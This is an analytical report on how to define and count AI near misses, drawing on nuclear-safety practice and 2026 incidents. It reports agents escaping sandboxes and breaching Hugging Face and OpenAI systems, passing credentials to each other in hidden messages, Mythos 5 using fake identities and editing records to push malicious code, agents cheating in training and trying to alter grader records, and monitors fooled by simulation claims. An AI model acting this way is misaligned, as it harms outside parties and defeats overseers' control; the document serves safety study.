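The definitions in the table differ partly because they measure distance to different events. The clinic bookings are a completed incident under the control definition, and a near miss for a patient who might have lost an appointment. They are a near miss for a catastrophe only if somebody can describe how bookings like these would lead to one. If the password had opened a region's ambulance dispatch system, the same behaviour would have been both a control incident and a near miss for deaths.

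This happens with real events too. In 2026, a model filed incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them, but Hoefer thinks the event looks a lot like a control incident.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates small departures from instructions from serious ones. It calls the small ones "deviations". An example is an agent that makes a purchase without asking for consent, although its developer trained it to ask before taking irreversible steps. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and a literal reading of its definition could include deviations. The playbook argues that this was probably not the intention, because it would make the category too broad.

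The OECD paper defines levels of harm that could serve as end points. A *serious incident*, one level above an ordinary incident, includes a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A *disaster*, the next level up, disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. An event can be a near miss for any of these. A disaster in this sense could be confined to one town, so studying global catastrophe would require a further level. The NRC's scores all refer to the same end point, core damage, but a list of 50 AI near misses would mean very little if some nearly caused a wrong payment and others nearly caused mass deaths.

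### How many barriers were left?

The federal phrase "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" covers both imminent control incidents, which may be one step away, and foreseeable ones, which may be several steps away. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026), a study of near misses in computer security, applies a stricter test to automated defences. It counts an attack stopped automatically as a near miss only if the system that stopped it was the final or nearly final barrier.

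To apply the last-barrier rule to the blocked payment, we need to know what else could have prevented the harm if the monitor had failed. The bank might have queried the transfer, or the supplier might have returned the money. If the harm in question is a catastrophe, the rule might leave almost nothing to study, since even an agent that breaks into a real company's network may be several failures away from causing one.

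Wei and Heim warn that companies exploit vague thresholds, citing the car industry as an example. The US road safety regulator had not made clear which documents about defects manufacturers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that problems were safety-related, and one later issued a recall for the same problem the regulator had identified.

The nuclear industry gets round this by reporting a wide range of events and leaving the NRC's analysts to calculate afterwards how close each came to an accident. Ortega points out that a company had to notify the NRC in 2024 because a plant's secondary containment was not working. Containment matters only if something else goes badly wrong first, and nothing suggested that the core was about to melt.

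Nobody yet has an accepted way to calculate it for AI. Until someone does, it seems better to keep the definition wide, record which barriers remained, and require that someone can explain how the event could have led to the harm. That requirement excludes events that would be dangerous only in some unspecified "different environment".

### Safeguards and luck

The AI Incident Database usually leaves out events that a built-in safeguard contained. According to van Steen and colleagues, Bair and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite for computer security in 2017, defining a near miss as an event that fell short of a full incident because some controls worked. An EU cybersecurity directive counts as near misses both events that someone prevented and events that didn't materialise.

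Van Steen and colleagues sort near misses by whether a person or a system ended the sequence of events, and whether by acting or by failing to act. In 2016, thieves tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. A Deutsche Bank employee saved about $850 million by querying a payment instruction that spelled "foundation" as "fandation". In that case a person acted, but a system can also stop an attack by not acting, as when the victim never installed the software update that the attacker's program was built for. The victim can't rely on that happening again.

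NRC analysts include events of both kinds, because they treat a barrier that worked as one that could have failed. The same approach gives very different probabilities for two of the invented events. If the payment monitor misses one unauthorised payment in 100, the blocked payment had a 0.01 chance of going through. If the clinic opens seven days in ten and the agent picked its date at random, the bookings had a 0.7 chance of landing on a working day. The second probability is 70 times the first, although nobody lost anything in either case.

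Excluding blocked events would also remove data needed to estimate the 0.01, because estimating how often a monitor fails requires counting the unauthorised payments it stopped as well as those it missed. The database's rule makes sense for a public record of harm, but it would be a mistake in a system for estimating risk. A busy monitor may block thousands of actions a day, many of them false alarms. Operators can count the blocked actions automatically and investigate only the unusual ones.

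### Does intent matter?

None of the definitions requires an agent to have intended harm. The STPA paper requires a near miss to be "unplanned", but its glossary avoids the word "accident" in order to cover deliberate misuse. "Unplanned" therefore presumably means unplanned by the people responsible for the system.

One practical reason to leave intent out of the definition is that people often can't establish it. The older coding of the AI Incident Database, which records intent separately from harm, lists 72 of 100 cases as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected and 24 as unclear. An AI agent's intentions are presumably harder to determine than a company's.

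But intent does affect what investigators can infer from an event about future ones. If an agent confused the practice clinic with the real one, the chance of a repeat may be fairly stable. If it was looking for a way out of the practice system, it may try again and will choose the weakest barrier it can find, so failure rates from ordinary use no longer apply. Investigators should therefore record any evidence of intent, but count the event either way.

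The dropped plan is better described as evidence of a hazard than as a near miss. It suggests that the model may deceive its overseers in some circumstances, but the model didn't act on it. It could be called a near miss because the only other thing that had to go wrong was for the model to carry it out. However, models may write down many options that they don't pursue, and if each one counted as a near miss, they could easily outnumber the events in which an agent did something. If the model had submitted the false report and a reviewer had caught it, that would have been a near miss for whatever harm the failed tests were meant to prevent.

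### One fault, 500 events

Thousands of copies of the same model may run at once, so a single fault can produce many events in an afternoon. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeat occurrences should count as one incident or many, but don't answer the question. Atherton and McGregor let editors label an event a "variant" of an earlier one if the system, causes and harms are all similar. They also allow one record for a whole campaign, with separate records for events within it that are worth finding on their own, but warn editors against creating a record for every post or transaction.

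That suits people who want to learn from the database, since 500 blocked payments with one cause are one thing to fix. It does not suit people who want to estimate risk. If a monitor misses one unauthorised payment in 1,000 and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 gets through is:

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

An analyst who recorded the 500 attempts as one event would put the chance at 0.001. But the independence assumption is doubtful. If the attempts are nearly identical, the monitor may well catch all of them or none, in which case 0.001 is closer to the truth. Counting them as 500 separate faults would be just as misleading, because it would greatly overstate how often new faults appear. Analysts need the number of occurrences, the number of distinct causes and the number of runs.

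### Terms from here on

For AI, *near miss* has the same broad meaning as for reactors, so any number of further failures can lie between the event and the harm. The harm must be named or clear from the context, and there must be a known path to it. An event can be a near miss whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm, and whether or not an attacker was involved. *Control incident* and *control near-miss* keep their federal meanings, which exclude actions that an attacker directed. *Hazard* has a narrower meaning than in the OECD's usage and refers only to a state of affairs, such as a missing safeguard or a model's tendency to deceive.

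## Is a dangerous-capability test result a near miss?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a defended network. A model that succeeds has only done what its testers asked, usually in a simulation where it can't hurt anyone. But if people were safe partly because no model could do this, they no longer have that protection.

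### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest *cyber range*, or simulated network for practising attacks. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it.

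| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it would beat this network at least 78% of the time.

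Eight months earlier, the best result was on a much easier range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three test conditions that made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with attacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access. AISI switches safeguards off to measure the most a model can do.

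In a real attack, each of these would be a further barrier. NRC analysts mark a barrier as failed only if it actually failed, whereas AISI's test started with several barriers already absent. So the 12 out of 12 result does not measure the probability that an attack on a real company would succeed.

AISI said the result also supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach the "Critical" cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy mostly tests the second ability. OpenAI had already rated both models Critical by the time AISI published, so the result mainly served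 as outside confirmation.

### The case against: nothing went wrong

In the Zero Energy runs, the testers told the model to attack a simulated network and it did. Nothing departed from normal operation, so there was no accident sequence for a barrier to stop. Similarly, companies that hire people to try to break into their networks don't call a successful attempt a near miss.

Most of the definitions discussed earlier also suggest that a dangerous-capability test result is not a near miss. The US federal guidance covers only uninstructed actions, and the AI Incident Database normally leaves out errors that stay inside testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, neither of which a capability test measures directly.

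Counting test results as near misses would also make the total depend mostly on how much testing people do. The 23 successful runs would become 23 near misses, and AISI could have doubled that number by running the test twice as many times.

### The case for: inability was a barrier

Until recently, well-run networks were safe from AI attacks partly because models weren't good enough to carry them out. In an event tree, this inability is a barrier like any other. If someone tells a model to break into a hardened network and the model fails, the sequence ends. People can rely on this barrier even though nobody installed it.

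Some developers explicitly rely on their models' lack of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from models that act against their developer's intentions, and its argument starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A test that found such capabilities would weaken the argument, even if no model had ever misused them. Under Ortega's proposal, such evidence about a released model would count as an incident.

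The nuclear programme counts faults found before an accident begins. The diesel generator that failed a test at Waterford was one of the ten precursors of 2024, although the test harmed nobody. The NRC counts the fault rather than the test that revealed it, and scores it by its ΔCDP, the risk it added while it was present.

The same distinction applies to AI. The capability is the precursor, and the test result is evidence that it exists. This also solves the counting problem, because AISI's 23 successful runs revealed one new precursor in each of two models, and repeating the test doesn't change that count.

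After testing Astra, then unreleased, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had Critical capability. In August 2026 it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent for risky actions. This looked like the response to a failed safety system, although no incident involving Astra had prompted it.

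The argument works only for capabilities that are part of a known path to harm. Breaking into networks qualifies, since criminals already do serious damage that way. The ability to speed up AI research is a less clear case, because people disagree about how it would lead to a catastrophe.

A capability test result is not a near miss. It can reveal a hazard, and that hazard is also a precursor if someone can describe how it could lead to the harm.

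### Where the reactor comparison fails

The ΔCDP formula requires a figure for how long a condition lasted. When a diesel generator fails and is repaired, the plant's records show roughly how long it was out of order. A model's dangerous capability has no end date, because safeguards add a new barrier but leave the ability in place for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model.

Capabilities also spread to other models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees cyber ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, developers will produce it even if they don't aim for it. In AISI's tests in 2025, *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. AISI later found narrower gaps, but warned that these do not predict whether open-weight models will match the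 most recent jumps. A developer can't enforce safeguards on a model that people run on their own computers. If a lag of 6 to 10 months held, attackers could have something like GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards in 2027.

It is also harder to say when a capability began. A diesel's fault must have appeared between its last successful test and the one it failed, but a model that fails a test may already have the capability if the testers stopped too early. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving as it used more computation, up to the limit the testers set, and expected it to improve further beyond that.

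A jump from no successes to all successes can also exaggerate how suddenly a capability arrived. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a model must get every one right. At 80% reliability per step, it succeeds about 1% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%. The security company Irregular also tested both generations of model on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any challenge in the top category. That improvement is large, but it looks much less sudden.

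The main difference is that a reactor fault is a temporary departure from the plant's design. Analysts can compare the plant with and without the fault because the fault will eventually be fixed. A new AI capability permanently changes the conditions for every later event. It therefore makes more sense to record the capability once and update the risk model, so that analysts no longer assume an attack will probably fail because the AI lacks the skill. The remaining protection has to come from other barriers, including better-defended networks.

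### What a model can do and what it does unasked

Capability tests show very little about a model's *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do without being asked. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could greatly accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and said it had not tried to assess the model's alignment. The Zero Energy results likewise don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would ever attack a network without being asked.

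How much this matters depends on the path to harm. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the criminal supplies the intention, so the model only has to be capable of helping and comply with the request. For an agent to cause a disaster that nobody asked for, it must have both the ability and some tendency to act that way. A test that finds a dangerous capability establishes only the ability.

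Propensity tests are designed to measure that tendency. For *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks inside deliberately weakened *sandboxes*, environments that limit what an agent can reach. Something outside each sandbox would have helped with the task. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that newer models reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but misused what they found only 0.6–1.6% of the time.

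Here the agent did something it wasn't asked to do, so the result is closer to a near miss than a capability test result is. But if everything within the agent's reach was staged, no real harm could have followed, and the result is evidence of a hazard rather than a near miss. California's reporting law similarly excludes deceptive behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. A test that reaches real systems can produce a real incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI capability test.

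### What does 1.5% mean for ordinary use?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes pre-release tests designed so that the model could solve the task only by leaving its test environment. The model tried to leave in 1.5% of those runs.

This figure resembles the 0.03 failure probability of a diesel in the worked example, which applies only when the plant needs the diesel. To turn 1.5% into a rate for ordinary use, we also need to know how often agents get tasks that they can't complete within their limits. If that happens in one run in 1,000, the expected rate is:

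0.001 × 0.015 = 0.000015

That is 15 attempts per million runs. If one run in 20 involves an impossible task, it is 750 per million. Both figures assume that the model tries to leave as often on real impossible tasks as it did in the test, and never on solvable ones.

The first assumption is doubtful because the rate depends heavily on the setting. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96%. The 1.5% rate therefore depends on both the model and the test, and a company that gives its agents different instructions could see a very different rate.

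Monitoring real use gives a more direct estimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model, reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model). This rate is at least 150 times lower than 1.5%, but it is per completion, and an agent may produce many completions in one run. With 100 per run and independent chances, 0.01% per completion would mean about 1% of runs. The figure also excludes any cases the monitors missed.

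### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, and this affects capability and propensity tests in different ways. A model can't fake breaking into Zero Energy, so a success shows that it has the ability, whatever it believed. A failure is more ambiguous because the model might have deliberately underperformed (*sandbagging*). Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no instances of sandbagging.

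A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the result of a propensity test in either direction, because the model might behave better if it thinks someone is watching or worse if it thinks nothing is real. The second possibility matters because the model can be wrong about what is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation.

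Anthropic has tried to measure how often models suspect they are being tested. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript of a behavioural test, and a judge scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 36% of transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. Cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

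How to interpret the 1.5% depends heavily on whether suspicion makes the model more or less likely to try to leave. Suppose, for illustration, that 36% of the impossible-task runs were also affected. If the model never tried to leave in those runs, all the attempts came from the other 64%, and the rate without suspicion is 0.015 ÷ 0.64, or about 2.3%. If every attempt came from the affected runs, the rate without suspicion is zero. Testers could narrow this range by reporting the rate separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion. They can also make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic based some of its alignment tests for Opus 5.5 on real incidents, although *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

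## What stopped the AI incidents of 2026 from doing more harm?

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems, tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and sent the police a false tip about a murder. Most of this happened during tests, and nobody had asked the agents to go beyond them. By the federal definition, the worst of these events were completed control incidents, so they were near misses only in the sense that something worse could have happened. In the largest one, the company under attack noticed the agents and cut them off. In others, nobody noticed for weeks or months, and the harm stayed small for less reassuring reasons, such as a spam filter or an agent's decision to stop.

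### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had trained the research model to be very persistent and did not plan to release it. Both models ran as agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

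According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began to reach the internet on July 8 through an unknown flaw in a shared service that supplied them with software packages. They were looking for the answers to their test and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them.

Hugging Face users had left some of their login credentials exposed online. On July 11, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break in. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers. They copied four private code repositories and took internal credentials. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that they reached five customer datasets, which appeared to be related to test material.

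On July 13, agents altered a private code repository and drafted a proposal to merge the change. The change was never merged, and Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in released software. Such a change could have spread to developers who rely on the site and done much more harm.

Accounts differ over what ended the attack. According to a timeline by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models ended it on July 13, while Dubach reports that Hugging Face cut their access that day. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained the attack. Hugging Face's version seems more plausible, because agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems six days later. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered had failed, but the agents could try something else.

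Hugging Face also noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits monitoring software that uses a language model to pick out real signals from daily noise. The company went public on July 16 without knowing whose agents had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach. OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to discover that its own agents were probably responsible.

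By then, agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. An agent had also replaced a trusted software image in a shared store with its own version. Any test machine that fetched the image would have run the agent's code automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine fetched it, and if none did, that was apparently only because none happened to need it.

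OpenAI later disclosed that agents had also used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other public services (eSecurity Planet, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had escaped from a sandbox (Stan, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, 2026).

### The warnings OpenAI had before July

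The Hugging Face breach had its own precursors. On May 8, during training, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that was impossible because its instructions depended on online files and the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get online through the package service and failed. By May 26, other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team saw some of the disallowed internet use.

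On June 26, agents in a security test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. Responders then discovered the takeover, shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

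Each of these events was a near miss for the Hugging Face breach, and the responders in July repaired what they found. But agents had also been using the package service to leave each other messages, sharing credentials and techniques. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant this was. A similar failure followed the 1977 Davis-Besse incident, when an NRC account described the faulty valve but left out the operators' interference with the pumps.

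A near miss during AI training may reveal a weakness and also make the behaviour more likely next time, whereas a valve that sticks at one reactor doesn't make valves elsewhere more likely to stick. OpenAI trained the research model during the period when agents could get online and leave messages, and it found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around the intended limits of a task. In one training run that contributed to the model, unauthorised probing of the surrounding systems became more common as training went on.

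### Four break-ins found in old transcripts

Anthropic's four incidents began with a configuration error. An outside partner had built security exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did. The usual cyber safeguards were off, and the seven runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

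In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model used credentials leaked from one of these systems to get into a security company's database.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, probably the clearest damage any 2026 test incident did to an outsider. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

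An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties. It had spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and had concluded that it was inside a complete replica. When it realised its mistake, it stopped at once. Anthropic then reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, and it kept attacking in most of these reruns, so its decision to stop was an unreliable barrier.

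In the remaining incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed these incidents at the time. The company found three of them by searching old transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. That search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, the evaluation organisation. They included the January incident, by then about seven months old. A much wider search found no other cases as serious.

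### The maintainer who refused the code

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models, with the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in the nine runs mentioned earlier, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

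In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic later called this "a severe form of dishonesty".

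The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public also suspected that it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. An agent had posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, the team had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. This was the fastest response by any organisation to its own agents in the best-known incidents of 2026, but some of the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alert, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

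AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, although it acknowledges that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people's vigilance. Reviewing code is part of a maintainer's job, so the maintainer's refusal was more than luck. But maintainers surely vary in how carefully they check, and the agent had chosen whom to approach.

### Telling the model that the target is real

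Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it attacked them only because it mistakenly believed this, correcting the belief should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added statements to it that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real, then let the model continue while another AI system simulated the results of its actions. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

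After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions.

When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%), though with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An explicit prohibition was clearly much better at preventing attacks than evidence about who might get hurt. It might work even better in an agent's original instructions, where operators would normally put it.

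Other models besides Mythos 5 also had a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap in three models, all from Anthropic. Models explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, so a monitor that looks for harmful intentions in a model's reasoning would often find nothing.

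These replays were simulations, so a model that decided nobody could get hurt was right. The researchers still recommend treating bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification when the people were real. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it suspected a simulation too often.

Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model, produced no attacks to analyse, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement in newer models comes from better training and how much from awareness of being tested.

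Newer models are not always safer, even in simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

### A false murder tip and 20 visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models that ran commands on outside servers, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic considers these events much less severe than the break-ins and says they had "minimal real-world impact".

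Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved killing and filled in a form that went to the Philadelphia police. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

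The police system flagged the tip as spam, so nobody passed it to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until September 28, when the company found it in its test logs 72 days after the model had sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

If the filter had let the tip through, a detective might have wasted time on it, and at worst an innocent person might have come under suspicion. The tip was vague and gave no name or contact details, which would have limited the damage. A more convincing false tip might have reached a detective, and there is no reason to think Anthropic would have found it sooner.

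Agents also filed the 20 incomplete visa applications mentioned earlier. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that they used the live site after their practice versions failed to load. They filed one application in May and 19 in August, and the department had processed none of them when the problem was discovered, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The three-month gap suggests that nobody had noticed or fixed the fault after the first application. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

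### Cheating that stayed inside the laboratory

When OpenAI investigated the origins of the Hugging Face breach, it also found cheating that had stayed within its own systems. In two tasks, training rewarded an agent for cheating. One agent had to save a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time, but the site didn't let it set the time, so it took full control of the machine and changed it. Another had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it obtained the original and copied it exactly.

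A grader that checks only finished work can't detect that an agent cheated. Some agents also tried to hide their cheating from automated graders by erasing or altering records of their actions. The agents discussed these attempts openly in their reasoning, and none of the attempts OpenAI found changed the records its graders and monitors read.

The evidence was intact, but OpenAI found these cases of cheating only when it reviewed old training runs after the breach. The cheating did not affect anyone outside OpenAI, but rewarding it may have encouraged the later behaviour that did.

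### Whose barriers held?

The table groups the events by what limited the harm.

| Event | What limited the harm | Who noticed | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Target cut off access | Target, then OpenAI | Private code, credentials and data taken |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Maintainer refused the code | Maintainer and AISI's security team | No harm found |
| False police tip | Spam filter | Anthropic, from logs | False record at the police department |
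| Visa applications | Nobody had processed them | Apparently Anthropic | 20 false applications |
| Anthropic's research model | Agent stopped itself | Anthropic, from transcripts | Third-party accounts breached |
| Mythos 5 on PyPI | Nothing prevented the break-in | Anthropic, from transcripts | Malicious package installed, database entered |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing prevented the break-in | Anthropic, from transcripts | User data copied, records deleted |
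| Early Opus 4.6 | Nothing prevented the break-in | Anthropic, from transcripts | Third-party systems breached |
| Cheating in OpenAI's training | Stayed inside OpenAI | OpenAI, from old training runs | Models rewarded for cheating |

In most of the cases where a safeguard stopped the sequence of events, it belonged to the affected outside party. Hugging Face had a security team and software that could detect the attack. A smaller company with neither might have learned about the break-in only from OpenAI, or not at all. AISI's shutdown is the main exception, though the maintainer in that case had already refused the code or was about to.

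The agents' aims also limited the damage. Anthropic found that its models pursued only the exercises they had been given, and OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers. An agent with the goal of making money or causing disruption could have done far more harm with administrator access to Hugging Face. Nobody had designed this protection, and it would be absent if a criminal directed the same agents.

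Several barriers were missing because the testers had removed them. OpenAI reports that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the test when run with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Anthropic found that the cyber safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. The companies ran these checks themselves, after they knew what to look for, but the results suggest that the same models would be much less likely to cause such incidents in ordinary products.

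Some monitors would have failed anyway. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they missed the PyPI incident because they too accepted Mythos 5's argument that it was in a simulation. The same mistaken reasoning therefore disabled two barriers, the model's own restraint and the monitor.

### Faulty test or misaligned model?

People disagree about how much these incidents reflect badly built tests and how much they reflect *misalignment*, a model's failure to act as its developer intended. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to lumping the incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he says.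 This describes Anthropic's incidents well but OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on June 27 and July 5, and the people who investigated them did not see how serious the problem was.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly said that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also misaligned, in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and pursued the task recklessly.

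Anthropic had initially relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same outputs from the incident without the preceding context. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic searched its training data for a single root cause and didn't find one. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

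OpenAI also calls its agents' behaviour misaligned, but attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The test was part of the cause. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages to each other. "Rare" is harder to accept, because agents had reached the internet in May and taken over the package service in June, and OpenAI's own review found such behaviour increasing during training.

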